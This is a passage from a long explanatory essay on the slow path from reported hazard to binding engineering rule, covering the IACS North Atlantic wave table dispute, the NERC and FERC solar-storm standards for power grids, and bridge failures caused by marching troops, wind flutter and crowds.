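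IACS began a review in 2016, according to The Motorship's *IACS updates Rec 34 with new wave scatter diagram*. It then set up a project team for 2018 to 2021 (IACS, *Status reports addressing observations*, 2018). In February 2021, IACS still listed the observation as open (IACS, 2021). Revision 2 of Rec 34 is dated December 2022, and IACS put it on its website in January 2023.

The old table used wave heights that sailors had estimated by eye. For the new one, IACS took the positions that ships broadcast between 2013 and 2020 and matched them with a hindcast, a computer reconstruction of the waves at each place and time. The new table describes much milder seas. The figures below, all in meters, come from *Comments on the review of the North Atlantic wave data* (2023), in which three shipowners' associations (ICS, INTERTANKO and INTERCARGO) and the Royal Institution of Naval Architects (RINA)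 objected to the change.

| | Revision 1 | Revision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Hs | 3.41 | 2.61 |
| 1-year Hs | 12.54 | 9.66 |
| 10-year Hs | 15.11 | 12.01 |
| 100-year Hs | 17.57 | 14.33 |

The auditors had asked about rougher seas and rogue waves, but the 100-year significant wave height came out 18% lower. Owners' associations complained and asked for harsher wave data, even though owners pay for the steel in a hull.

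A table of this kind describes sea states, so it cannot contain a rogue wave. Single waves enter only when an engineer calculates what happens to a ship within each sea state. IACS changed some assumptions at that step, such as how waves spread in different directions. But the objectors mentioned rogue waves only when they quoted the audit, and IACS did not mention them in its detailed replies. The argument had shifted to how rough the sea states are.

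### The objections and the replies

The main objection was that most ships steer around storms, so a table built from their tracks leaves out the worst seas. ICS, INTERTANKO, INTERCARGO and RINA listed ways a ship can still get caught in a storm. Its engine may fail, the storm may change course, the forecast may be wrong, or the master may turn back to answer a distress call. They argued that designers should make hulls strong enough for these cases rather than count on every ship avoiding bad weather.

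IACS replied in *Comments on document MSC 108/19* (2024) that it had filtered the tracks only by ship type and length, so the data still include ships that were caught in storms. IACS wants to know how likely a ship is to meet a given load, and a storm in an empty part of the ocean doesn't affect that probability. It later added that the old table was also limited to waves that ships met, because sailors could only report the waves around their own ships.

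IACS's logic is sound if future ships avoid storms as well as ships did from 2013 to 2020. The objectors argue that whether a hull is strong enough then depends on forecasts and its crew's decisions. The disagreement is partly about what a hull is for, so more wave data will not settle it.

The objectors also criticized the larger sea area. The old table stopped at about 38 degrees north, while the new one extends to 30 degrees, almost as far south as the Canary Islands, where the sea is usually calmer. IACS answered that many ships cross the Atlantic there, and that the extension lowered extreme loads by only 3% on average while more than tripling the amount of data. If the 3% figure is right, the larger area explains little of the 18% drop in the 100-year Hs.

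IACS attributes much of the difference to errors in the old data. Its *Comments on document MSC 109/4/1* (2024) explains that the sailors' highest category began at 11 to 12 meters, so statisticians had to extrapolate everything above it. Some sea states in the old table were physically impossible, because the waves would have broken. The objectors pointed to British government figures, from a computer model checked against measurements, that put the 100-year Hs above 18 meters in parts of the northeast Atlantic. Those are the roughest parts, whereas the table averages over a wide area, but the figures suggest that 17.57 meters was not absurd for the ocean itself.

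IMO's auditors reviewed Revision 2 in 2024 and found stronger evidence on this point. IACS had also produced a table without the ship tracks, and its wave heights were similar to the old ones for a wide range of return periods. The auditors concluded that the drop came from the larger area combined with the effect of ships' routes and storm avoidance. IACS called this misleading because errors in the old data could have made the two tables agree by chance. That is possible, but IACS had not measured the effect of those errors and considered doing so unnecessary.

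The auditors also worried that seven years of data might miss rare storms. IACS replied that the data cover about 4,500 ship-years and that those seven years were rather harsh. But the ship-years are not independent, because many ships sailed through the same few winters. If they were independent, they would contain on average 180 loads at the 25-year level, which would be plenty for a statistical estimate. The auditors noted that IACS had not shown how far the records depend on one another.

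### Milder seas, stronger ships

IACS's best answer to the charge that it was weakening ships is that its new rules will require stronger hulls. Revision 2 does not by itself set a hull's strength. The loads in the current rules for tankers and bulk carriers are only weakly connected to the old wave table, and IACS is recalculating them with better software. Cho (2025), the chair of IACS's hull panel, presented the results to a meeting of dry cargo shipowners in *Presentation on CSR updates*. The wave loads that bend a hull are 3 to 21% higher than in the current rules, and those that shear it are 64 to 80% higher.

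The objectors can still be right that harsher wave data would give higher loads. According to the auditors, extreme loads calculated directly from the new table can be 10 to 30% lower than those from the old one. Hulls may therefore become stronger than they are today but still be weaker than they would have been with the old wave data. IACS accepts this range for direct calculations but not for its rules, which it did not derive from the old table.

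Higher loads will also not lead to a fully matching increase in steel. IACS is still working on how to calculate hull strength and how much to require. Cho wrote that the shear check needs adjusting to avoid thickening hull parts unreasonably. By the current method, one large bulk carrier has 102% of the required bending strength, and the new loads would reduce that to 94%. Whether such a design has to change depends on the criteria IACS chooses.

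Cho's figures also partly support the objectors on the sea area. Leaving out the southern part would typically raise the main hull loads by another 4 to 5%, and he accepted that the northern area may be a suitable conservative basis for checking ultimate strength. He wanted the larger area because of fatigue, the gradual cracking caused by repeated smaller waves. In data from more than 40,000 ships, none had experienced fatigue loads as high as the northern table implies. IACS could in principle use one area for strength and another for fatigue, but Revision 2 uses a single table for both.

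### Where the matter stands in late 2026

In September 2024, the auditors reported that they had not found enough evidence that Revision 2 represents North Atlantic conditions, and recommended a further revision. IACS agreed to write one and promised more detail about its assumptions and statistics, but not different wave data. In a second set of *Comments on document MSC 109/4/1* (2024), it also asked IMO to reaffirm the importance of good seamanship and proper operation.

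Four shipping states and territories joined several of the earlier objectors in going further and asking IMO to recommend that nobody use Revision 2 for class rules or ship designs until auditors had accepted a new version (Cyprus, Greece, Malta, Hong Kong, China, ICS, BIMCO, INTERCARGO and RINA, *Current status of IACS Rec.34/Rev.2*, 2024). They added that the table makes no allowance for higher waves in a warmer climate. IACS had already answered that projected changes in North Atlantic wave height range from a decrease of half a meter to an increase of half a meter, and that its table could accommodate such a change. In December 2024, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee called for a revision with more detailed information and for a new audit alongside the changes to the ship rules (IMO, *Maritime Safety Committee*, 2024).

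The March status report by IACS (2026) lists two open audit observations, but not the one about old wave data and rogue waves. These reports omit every observation on which IACS considers its work complete. The observation was already missing from the IACS (2024) report, which covers the situation at the end of August 2024, before the committee discussed the new audit. That report refers readers to earlier documents for completed items, including one from 2023 in which IACS described Revision 2 as the result of its review. IACS therefore seems to have counted the observation as finished once it had published the new table, and it did not reopen it when the auditors were not convinced. Work on the wave loads continues under a separate observation, which asks IACS to compare its calculated loads with experiments or experience at sea.

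The dispute came up again in May 2026, when IMO's safety committee considered the case of Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia, the Indonesian classification society. Auditors had found a fault in how the society used the wave table and later accepted its correction. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records one delegation's objection that Revision 2 still seemed to be in use without a documented study of its consequences. The committee accepted the correction but asked the auditors to explain their conclusion at its next session, due in December 2026. It also confirmed that IACS's current rules for tankers and bulk carriers still comply with IMO's goals.

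IACS (2025) expects the new rules to take effect in July 2029, about 14 years after the audit and more than 34 years after the Draupner measurement. Cho's list of the planned changes contains no separate allowance for rogue waves.

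## When no one is responsible for the rule: solar storms and power grids

Rogue waves were slow to enter design rules because specialists first doubted the reports and then disagreed about the numbers. Power engineers had less reason to doubt solar storms. One had disturbed power grids in 1940, and another blacked out Quebec in March 1989. But until 2005 nobody in the United States could make a reliability rule binding on every power company, and the regulator that gained this authority did not order a standard for solar storms until 2013.

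### From the sun to the transformer

A solar storm starts when the sun ejects a cloud of charged particles toward Earth. The trip takes 17 to 96 hours, according to *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016), an order by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US grid. When the particles arrive, they disturb Earth's magnetic field, and the changing magnetic field induces an electric field in the ground. This electric field, measured in volts per kilometer (V/km), is stronger when the magnetic field changes faster and where the rock conducts electricity poorly. It is also usually stronger near the magnetic poles.

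Transformers connect high-voltage lines to the ground at both ends. The electric field acts like a battery, driving a geomagnetically induced current (GIC) up through one transformer, along the line and down through another. A field of 3 V/km puts 300 volts along a 100-kilometer line. That is very little compared with the line's operating voltage of several hundred thousand volts, but the line's resistance is so low that 300 volts can drive dozens of amperes through it.

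A geomagnetically induced current (GIC) changes direction over minutes, while the grid's current reverses 120 times a second in North America, so a GIC affects a transformer much like direct current. The transformer's iron core can carry only a limited amount of magnetism. The GIC shifts that magnetism in one direction, so the core reaches its limit, or saturates, during half of every cycle. Some of the magnetic field then leaks out of the core and heats nearby metal parts, which can ruin the insulation. A saturated transformer also distorts the current and draws much more reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields in equipment and which a grid needs to hold its voltage.

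Heating damages individual transformers over time, but voltage collapse can take down a whole grid in minutes. GICs can peak at many places at once (Olson, 2026, *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid*), so many transformers may draw extra reactive power at the same moment. Meanwhile, the distorted current can trip protective relays, which switch off the devices that support the voltage, and the grid can then black out even if no transformer overheats.

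### The record up to 1989

The most famous solar storm, in September 1859, disrupted telegraph lines before power grids existed. Another, in May 1921, disrupted telegraphs and telephones and burned down a telephone exchange in Sweden. During a storm on March 24, 1940, power companies in the United States and Canada reported voltage swings and equipment that switched itself off. By the 1970s, engineers had described how a geomagnetically induced current (GIC) saturates a transformer. The hazard had then passed the first three of the six stages from report to rule.

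On March 13, 1989, a solar storm took about a minute to disable seven devices that supported the voltage on Quebec's grid, and the grid collapsed soon afterwards. Six million people lost power, most of them for about nine hours. The storm caused both kinds of failure, since it also overheated a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey.

Hydro-Québec, the province's utility, changed its relay settings and later fitted its long lines with capacitors, which block direct current. It owned the lines and had just suffered the blackout, so it did not need an outside body to order these changes. US companies did not have to make the same changes.

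### What filled the 24 years

For the first 16 of the 24 years after the Quebec blackout, grid operating rules were not legally binding. The North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body, wrote them, and companies followed them voluntarily. Congress changed this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after a blackout that cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. That blackout began with overgrown trees and a software fault in Ohio, not a solar storm. As with Norway's check for extreme waves, a different kind of disaster prompted the change.

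Under the act, FERC approves and enforces reliability standards but does not write them. According to NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2020), FERC can order NERC, the industry body's successor, to submit a standard on a given matter, but NERC drafts the text, and industry stakeholders must approve it before NERC's board adopts it and sends it to FERC.

| Date | Step | Full years since the Quebec blackout |
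|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Congress gives FERC power over reliability standards | 16 |
| July 2006 | FERC certifies NERC to write them | 17 |
| May 2013 | FERC orders standards for solar storms (Order 779) | 24 |
| June 2014 | FERC approves the operating standard, EOP-010-1 (Order 797) | 25 |
| September 2016 | FERC approves the planning standard, TPL-007-1 (Order 830) | 27 |
| November 2018 | FERC approves TPL-007-2, which adds a test for local peaks (Order 851) | 29 |
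| October 2020 | TPL-007-4 takes effect, with a duty to fix weaknesses that this test finds | 31 |

FERC had the authority to act on solar storms once NERC was certified, but it took almost seven years to issue Order 779. Part of the reason may be that FERC began with rules that already existed. In 2007 it approved 83 standards, many of which grew out of the old voluntary rules, but there was no solar storm standard for it to adopt. The sun was also fairly quiet, which gave FERC little reason to hurry. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 "Gannon" G5 Storm* (Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues, 2025) describes the two decades after a severe storm in October 2003 as largely mild.

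New Zealand moved faster without a comparable order. In November 2001 a solar storm damaged a transformer in Dunedin beyond repair. Transpower, which owns and operates the national transmission grid, developed a procedure for its control room in the early 2000s. Transpower would lose the transformers and could also change how the grid ran, which supports the view that divided responsibility slowed the United States. But the procedure covered only the lower South Island. Transpower did not have a plan for the whole country until 2022, after researchers modeled extreme storms and found damaging currents in 13 to 35% of its transformers.

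Once FERC acted, the written rules followed fairly quickly. The Electricity Forum's *FERC proposes reliability improvements for power grid* reports that FERC first proposed to give NERC 90 days to write a standard on operating procedures and six months to write one on assessing and protecting the grid. The final order extended these deadlines to six and 18 months. NERC filed the second standard, on planning, in January 2015, and FERC approved it 20 months later, after 28 organizations had filed comments.

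A binding operating standard came 74 years after the 1940 disturbances and 25 years after the Quebec blackout. A planning standard followed two years later.

### The benchmark event

The operating standard requires companies to have procedures for a solar storm. The planning standard requires them to simulate, every 60 months, how their grid would respond to a storm of defined severity, called the benchmark event. The planning standard applies to grids with grounded transformers connected at 200,000 volts or more.

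NERC set the benchmark at a storm with a 1-in-100-year frequency. By the return-period formula, the chance that at least one such storm occurs between one assessment and the next is about 5%. The reference field is 8 V/km, which stands for such a storm at 60 degrees geomagnetic latitude (latitude measured from the magnetic poles) over Quebec's poorly conducting rock. Planners scale it to their own region:

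E = 8 × α × β

Here E is the peak electric field in V/km, α is a factor for geomagnetic latitude that runs from 0.1 to 1.0, and β is a factor for ground conductivity that runs from 0.21 to 1.17. The benchmark also includes a record of the storm at 10-second intervals over several days, because how hot a transformer gets depends on how long the current lasts. NERC based the record on measurements from an observatory in Ottawa during the 1989 storm.

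The center of New Hampshire, for example, lies at about 53 degrees geomagnetic latitude. The standard's formula for the latitude factor, 0.001 × e^(0.115L), where L is the latitude in degrees, gives 0.44. The factor for New England's rock is 0.81, so the benchmark field is 8 × 0.44 × 0.81, or about 2.9 V/km, a little over a third of the field in Quebec. In Texas, where the latitude factor is close to its minimum, the field is about 1 V/km or less.

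Suppose a 100-kilometer line in New Hampshire runs in the direction of the field, and each of its three phases has a resistance of 4 ohms (an invented figure), including the path through the transformers and the ground. The field puts 290 volts along the line, which drives 72 amperes (A) through each phase. In a real grid, several lines meet at each transformer, and their currents can add up or partly cancel, so planners need a model of the network.

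If the modeled current in a transformer is 75 A per phase or more, the owner has to assess whether the transformer would overheat. The transformers in the example are just below the threshold, at 72 A, so they don't need this assessment. A transformer that reaches 75 A is not necessarily in danger, since some can tolerate more. Planners must separately check whether the system's voltage stays within limits they set themselves. If the system fails the requirements, they need a corrective action plan.

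The 8 V/km figure is based on a short record. FERC's *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018) describes how NERC derived it from 1993–2013 data from 39 magnetic stations in northern Europe. NERC had to extrapolate from about 20 years of data to a 100-year storm, much as engineers do with wind and waves. The data also exclude the Quebec storm and the storms of 1859 and 1921, which all happened before 1993.

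### Averages, local peaks and cost

NERC averaged the readings from stations within squares 500 kilometers wide, a method called spatial averaging. In an invented example, four stations in a square measure fields of 20, 4, 4 and 4 V/km, for an average of 8 V/km. This average may describe the strain on a large grid's voltage reasonably well, because that strain depends on many transformers over a wide area. But it understates the field near the first station, where a transformer is exposed to 20 V/km.

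Critics said that NERC's method understated the threat. In *Electric Reliability Standards for Solar Geomagnetic Disturbances*, Popik, Baker and Harris (2017) told FERC that the benchmark was so optimistic that no company would have to install protective hardware. They wanted a higher benchmark that varied less from region to region. This would also have given some protection against the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, so the dispute was partly about which hazards the standard should cover.

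Before FERC approved the standard, Mark Lauby of NERC defended the 1-in-100-year benchmark, saying it would protect against a repeat of the 1989 storm and against substantially stronger ones. He described the benchmark storm as the most severe to expect in a century, but a storm at least that strong is more likely than not to occur in any given century. A regulator that wanted more safety could have chosen a rarer storm, as building codes do for wind.

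FERC accepted the benchmark but not its sole reliance on spatially averaged data. It objected that spatial averaging was new in this context and that little research existed on how large an area to use. In Order 830, FERC told NERC to revise the benchmark so that it no longer rested only on averaged data. When it later ruled on rehearing requests, FERC repeated that NERC also had to study how the averaging area affects the results.

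NERC kept the 8 V/km reference field and added a second test, the supplemental event, which uses 12 V/km to account for local peaks. For the example line in New Hampshire, this raises the field to a little over 4 V/km and the current to more than 100 A per phase, above the 85 A at which the supplemental test requires a heating assessment. A transformer can therefore need a heating assessment under the supplemental test even when the original test, based on average fields, doesn't require one.

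At first, companies had to test for the supplemental event but did not have to fix any weakness it revealed. Several commenters wanted FERC to wait for more research before requiring repairs. FERC replied that NERC would finish the relevant studies before the revised standard was due, and saw "no basis, technical or otherwise" for treating the two tests differently. The industry approved the resulting standard, TPL-007-4, with 78.95% of the vote in November 2019. (TPL-007-3 had only added an option for Canada.)

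FERC also set the deadlines. A company has one year to write a corrective action plan, then two years to complete changes that need no hardware and four years for those that do. NERC had wanted companies to be able to extend these periods on their own when events were beyond their control, but FERC required them to ask first. All of these changes made the standard stricter, and FERC had to order each one. This partly supports the critics' complaint that a standard written and approved by the industry will tend to be weak. It also shows that a regulator can correct some of that weakness, although FERC left the figure of 8 V/km in place.

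Whether companies should install hardware in any case depends partly on cost. A GIC blocking device, placed between a transformer and the ground, stops the direct current. Thomas Popik of the Foundation for Resilient Societies told FERC in 2016 that about 2,500 locations needed protection, which would cost each ratepayer 58 cents per year. He also cited a lower estimate of 20 cents by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He argued that the standard required only "paper studies" that would show protection to be unnecessary.

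These estimates make protection look very cheap, but the critics' own figures differ. In 2026, two groups put the cost of protecting the US grid at about $4 billion. Charging about 150 million electricity customers 58 cents a year each would raise $87 million a year, so raising $4 billion would take 46 years. The $4 billion figure includes protection against a nuclear pulse, so the two estimates may not cover the same work.

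FERC's Order 779 required more than studies but did not make hardware compulsory. A company with a demonstrated weakness could not rely on operating procedures and training alone. The options included blocking devices and stricter specifications for new equipment. A company whose assessment shows no weakness does not have to install anything, so the size of the benchmark storm largely determines who has to pay.

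### The storm of May 2024

The strongest solar storm in about 20 years hit Earth from May 10 to 12, 2024. Specialists named it the Gannon storm after Jennifer Gannon, a space weather researcher who had helped develop the industry's models and who died that month.

The North American grid remained stable and served all its customers during the 2024 storm, according to Olson, who manages reliability assessments at NERC. GICs were the highest in NERC's database, which goes back to 2013, and exceeded 90 A in five of NERC's six regions. Companies reported five equipment events: two outages of voltage-support devices, one outage of overvoltage protection, one generator shutdown, and one reduction in another generator's output by operators. The loss of voltage support had started the collapse in Quebec, but the 2024 outages were isolated. Early warnings also gave operators time to prepare.

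In New Zealand, magnetic variations were the largest since digital recording began, and Transpower used its national plan for the first time. The full plan disconnects 24 lines and part of one transformer to reduce geomagnetically induced currents at the most vulnerable transformers without cutting off customers. Its developers had tested each step in Transpower's simulator because some of the lines are the only direct link between two substations.

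The highest GIC that Transpower measured after it put the plan into effect was about 113 A, at a transformer in Dunedin. Using a model, Mac Manus and colleagues calculate that the current there would have reached about 200 A without the plan, partly because a transformer at a neighboring substation had tripped. The estimated reduction is therefore more than 40%. Earlier simulations showed a smaller average benefit across the network, with the plan reducing the hourly average GIC by 16% and lowering it at 27 of the 30 transformers most at risk.

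The standard's threshold of 75 A is per phase, but these figures are for a transformer's neutral, the connection to the ground that carries the current of all three phases together. For a simple transformer, 113 A in the neutral is about 38 A per phase, the modeled 200 A is about 67 A, and the 90 A that Olson reports is 30 A. New Zealand does not follow the US standard, but none of these currents would have triggered a heating assessment under it.

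The storm does not show that the US benchmark is high enough, because it was smaller than the storms the benchmark is meant to cover. It reached about 410 nanoteslas on the usual index of how far a storm weakens Earth's magnetic field, compared with 589 for the 1989 storm. The index is a rough guide, since the electric field at a given place depends on how fast the magnetic field changes there. But a grid that withstands a moderate load may still fail under a higher one, and saturation can get worse quickly as the current grows.

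A quiet record is also weak evidence of how often benchmark storms occur. Suppose no storm reached the benchmark in North America in the 35 years from the Quebec storm to May 2024. If such storms occur once in 100 years on average, the chance of this is 0.99^35, or 70%. If they occur once in 50 years, it is still 49%. The record is consistent with both rates, so it can hardly show that NERC chose the right one.

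The storm does not prove that the benchmark is too low either, since the grid did not fail and few companies reported damage. Olson reports good agreement between the GICs measured during the storm and those calculated by the utilities' models in the areas analyzed so far. This makes it more likely that a planner who enters a field of 8 V/km will get roughly the right currents, but it does not show that 8 V/km is the right field to enter.

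### The complaint of 2026

On March 9, 2026, two advocacy groups, the Center for Security Policy and the Secure the Grid Coalition, asked FERC to reopen the matter. Their *Complaint and Petition* (2026) called for every company on the main grid to assess its equipment against a field of 85 V/km, more than ten times the reference value. Companies would have to assume that their transformers were fully loaded and account for the transformers' age. The groups also asked FERC to let companies recover the cost of the studies and protective equipment from customers.

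The 85 V/km field comes from an international standard for nuclear electromagnetic pulses. On the example line in New Hampshire, it would drive more than 2,000 A through each phase instead of 72 A. The 85 V/km figure is not evidence of how strong a solar storm can be, though a government may separately want its grid to survive a nuclear attack.

The groups' more direct argument about the benchmark is that a standard for 100-year storms should have included the storm of 1921, which they say produced 20 V/km and was the largest in a century. They have a point that NERC left out the most extreme events by relying on data from 1993 onward. But the largest storm in a given century is not necessarily a 100-year storm. A 500-year storm, for example, has an 18% chance of occurring in any particular century. A local peak of 20 V/km also cannot be compared directly with the benchmark, which is an average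 over a 500-kilometer square, although it is well above the 12 V/km of the supplemental event too.

The groups' economic case is harder to accept. They cite studies of insurance claims, among other sources, to say that GICs cost the United States about $10 billion a year by distorting the current and damaging equipment. If so, a $4 billion investment would pay for itself in less than five months, and companies and insurers would have a strong reason to make it without a rule. The five equipment events reported in May 2024 also seem few for such an expensive hazard, although NERC's figures leave out damage to customers' own equipment.

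The groups also argue that operating procedures can make matters worse, because nobody has tested whether circuit breakers can interrupt large GICs. Transpower disconnected lines during the 2024 storm without harming its network, but the currents were far below those of an extreme storm. The complaint also includes a newer risk, which is that many large data centers switch to backup power when the grid is disturbed, so a storm could suddenly remove thousands of megawatts of demand and unbalance the grid further.

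Other regulators now rely on the standard too. In 2011, the Foundation for Resilient Societies petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to prepare for a long power failure that leaves nuclear plants dependent on their own generators. The NRC denied the petition in May 2025, and Secure the Grid Coalition (2025) objected that the NRC had justified the denial by citing the standard FERC had approved. If the benchmark is too low, an error in one agency's rule can affect another agency's decisions.

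FERC (2026) gave the public until March 30 to comment on the complaint. Mattson, Thomas and McGhee (2026), New Hampshire legislators from both parties, were among those who wrote in support. They had just learned about the issue at a hearing and had sponsored a state bill on it. NERC asked FERC to deny the complaint, arguing that its standards were sufficient (RTO Insider, *NERC Pushes Back on GIC Complaint*, 2026).

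FERC denied the complaint by the end of August 2026. In a concurring statement (*Docket No. EL26-49-000*, 2026), one commissioner stressed that the standards address natural storms and cover the high end of a 1-in-100-year event, and urged NERC, the industry and researchers to keep improving how they monitor, model and limit the effects of these storms.

TPL-007-4 therefore remains in force, and companies are working through another round of assessments. The Texas grid operator is using both the benchmark and the supplemental event in its 2026 study (Thornton, 2026, *2026 Geomagnetic Disturbance Vulnerability Assessment (GMDVA) Update*). PJM, which operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, planned to start collecting new data for its model in the second quarter of the year (Sliwa, 2026, *TPL-007-4 Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*).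 A company that finds a weakness in 2026 that needs new hardware will have until about 2031 to install it.

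## When knowledge is forgotten or not shared: swaying bridges

American power engineers knew what a solar storm could do to a grid, but for years nobody could make a binding rule about it. Bridge engineers, by contrast, lost track of what others had already seen. Wind wrecked several suspension bridges in the 19th century, before it destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. At least a dozen bridges had swayed sideways under walking crowds before London's Millennium Bridge did so on its opening day in 2000.

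Resonance explains what happens when soldiers march across a bridge in step. Wind and ordinary crowds can instead cancel the damping that normally makes a bridge's movements die away, so that a small movement keeps growing. Popular accounts often wrongly blame resonance for all of these failures.

### Marching in step

After a single push, a bridge swings at its natural frequencies, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. It has separate frequencies for bouncing, swaying sideways and twisting, and engineers call each pattern of movement a mode. Damping is the loss of energy, for example through friction, that brings the bridge back to rest. Engineers express it as a percentage of critical damping, the smallest amount that would keep the bridge from swinging back and forth. Many steel footbridges have 1% or less. At 1%, each swing is about 6% smaller than the one before.

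Resonance occurs when an outside force repeats at one of a bridge's natural frequencies, so that each push adds to the swing. The swing stops growing once the bridge loses as much energy per cycle as the pushes supply. At 1% damping, the swing reaches 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50 times the deflection that the same force would cause if it pressed steadily. Low and Burnton write in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation* that most of the British Army marches at 120 paces a minute. A column in step therefore pushes down on the deck at 2 Hz, which is near a vertical natural frequency of many footbridges.

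On April 12, 1831, the Broughton Suspension Bridge near Manchester collapsed under marching troops. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the first documented incident of its kind. The army responded with an operating rule rather than a design rule, requiring soldiers to break step before crossing a bridge. The rule costs nothing and also protects old bridges, but it works only when people are moving to a regular beat and someone can order them to break it.

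Breaking step may not have been enough at Angers, France, where a suspension bridge collapsed under a battalion in 1850 and killed 226 soldiers. By most accounts the men had already broken step, in a strong wind, when the deck began to sway. Belykh and colleagues quote a report that the movement "involuntarily gave the soldier a certain cadence". That description fits a crowd reacting to a moving deck at least as well as it fits soldiers marching in formation. Investigators also found corroded cables, so marching alone cannot account for the collapse.

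### Wind failures and the theory of lighter decks

The Brighton Chain Pier, a row of suspension spans on the south coast of England, lost part of its deck in storms in 1833 and 1836. William Reid, an army officer, recorded the second failure in drawings that show the deck twisting before it broke. In 1854, a gale destroyed the Wheeling Suspension Bridge over the Ohio River. The bridge's span of 1,010 feet (308 meters) had been the longest in the world when it opened in 1849. A local newspaper described the deck rising, falling and writhing in the gale.

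American builders such as John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, responded with heavier decks, deep stiffening trusses and extra stays. Adding these features became a habit, but no written rule specified which of them protected a bridge against wind. A later designer with a good reason to leave them out could do so without failing any check.

Deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published in 1888, supplied that reason. Engineers had previously assumed in their calculations that a suspension cable keeps its shape when traffic crosses, so the deck had to be stiff enough to spread the load. Melan accounted for the way the cable changes shape as the deck sags, and its tension then resists further movement. This effect is large in a long, heavy bridge, so the deck can be much shallower and cheaper. Leon Moisseiff applied the theory to the Manhattan Bridge,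 which opened in 1909, and became the leading American expert on it.

The theory was right about the loads it dealt with, which were the weight of traffic and the steady sideways pressure of wind. It said nothing about a deck that moves and changes the airflow around it. Because bridges designed with it stood up well at first, designers went further:

| Bridge | Opened | Main span | Depth of deck girder or truss | Span divided by depth |
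|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, New York | 1903 | 1,600 ft | 40 ft | 40 |
| Golden Gate, San Francisco | 1937 | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, New York | 1939 | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, Washington | 1940 | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 350 |
| Tacoma Narrows, replacement | 1950 | 2,800 ft | 33 ft | 85 |

State engineers first planned trusses 25 feet deep for the Tacoma bridge. Moisseiff, whom the state hired as a consultant, replaced them with solid plate girders 8 feet deep, which saved millions of dollars. The deck was also only 39 feet wide, so it had little resistance to twisting. Engineers could have read about the wind failures at Brighton and Wheeling, but those bridges seemed to belong to a time before modern calculation. In 1941, after the Tacoma collapse, the engineering professor James Kip Finch published a history of the earlier wind failures in the trade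 press.

### Why Tacoma was not simple resonance

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge bounced visibly from the day it opened in July 1940. On November 7, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour (19 meters per second), the bouncing changed to a violent twisting, about once every five seconds (0.2 Hz). The main span broke up about an hour later.

Physics textbooks long used the film of the collapse to illustrate resonance. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* traces how later authors rejected this explanation, with a 1991 article by K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan as an important source. Resonance needs a force that repeats at the right frequency, which a steady wind doesn't provide by itself. The textbooks attributed the force to vortices, the eddies that break away alternately from the top and bottom of an object in a stream of air. But Billah and Scanlan calculated that a deck of this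 depth in that wind would shed vortices at about 1 Hz, five times the frequency of the twisting and too fast to drive it.

A resonant response should also peak at one wind speed and shrink at higher speeds. Physics Today reports that the physicist Bernard Feldman looked for such a peak in the data on the twisting motion and found "no resonance behavior in the amplitude".

The twisting fed itself. When the deck tilted, it changed the airflow, and the changed airflow pushed the deck further in the direction in which it was already moving. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a short mathematical version based on Billah and Scanlan. If θ is the angle of twist, then:

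θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here θ′ is the speed of the twisting and θ″ its acceleration, ω is 2π times the natural frequency, b is the bridge's own damping, and a is the effect of the wind, which depends on wind speed. If a is smaller than b, any movement dies away. If a exceeds b, the total damping is negative and the twist grows in proportion to e^((a−b)t/2), where t is time. With a − b at 0.01 per second (an invented figure), the twist would double about every 140 seconds. Engineers call this kind of instability flutter.

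Structure magazine attributes the bridge's earlier, milder bouncing to vortex lock-in, in which vortices form at the bridge's natural frequency. This motion limits itself as it grows. The large vortices around the twisting deck resulted from the twisting and were not its main cause.

An engineer can avoid resonance by moving the bridge's natural frequency away from the frequency of the force. To avoid flutter, the engineer has to find the wind speed at which the total damping reaches zero, and then change the shape, stiffness or damping of the deck until that speed is higher than any that will occur at the site.

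Designers of large bridges changed their practice almost at once. They tested models in wind tunnels, gave the replacement at Tacoma deep open trusses, and added trusses to the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in the 1940s. General rules came much later. British engineers discussed draft rules at a conference in 1981, and the Department of Transport issued a dedicated standard for aerodynamic effects, BD 49, in 1993. In the United States, the standard highway specification was meant for ordinary bridges with spans up to 500 feet. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) told designers to account for instability in wind in a new specification, first published in 1994. Under that specification, a bridge is considered sensitive to wind if its span is more than 30 times its width or depth, and the span of the original Tacoma bridge was 72 times its width.

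The British standard came 157 years after Reid's drawings and 53 years after Tacoma. The 53-year delay probably did less harm than its length suggests, because very long bridges are few, each has a specialist team, and after 1940 no such team could overlook the wind. But there was no equivalent of the Tacoma film for sideways swaying under crowds until 2000.

### Crowds that made bridges sway

A person who takes two steps a second pushes left with one foot and right with the other, so the sideways force repeats at 1 Hz. This force is about a tenth as strong as the vertical force. Engineers also assumed that most of the sideways pushes in a crowd cancel. The pushes of N people whose steps are randomly timed add up to roughly those of √N people in step, so 2,000 walkers count as about 45. By this reasoning, sideways forces from a crowd were too small to worry about.

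Experience had already contradicted it. Belykh and colleagues list 12 cases of sideways movement reported between 1880 and 1999, not counting Angers. Half of them are in this table:

| Year reported | Bridge | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Erlach footbridge, Germany | Strong swaying with 300 to 400 people crossing |
| 1975 | Auckland Harbour Bridge, New Zealand | Swayed at 0.67 Hz during a demonstration |
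| 1977 | Groves Bridge, Chester, England | Swayed when full of spectators at a rowing regatta |
| 1990 | Footbridge at the National Exhibition Centre, Birmingham, England | Swayed at 0.7 Hz after major events |
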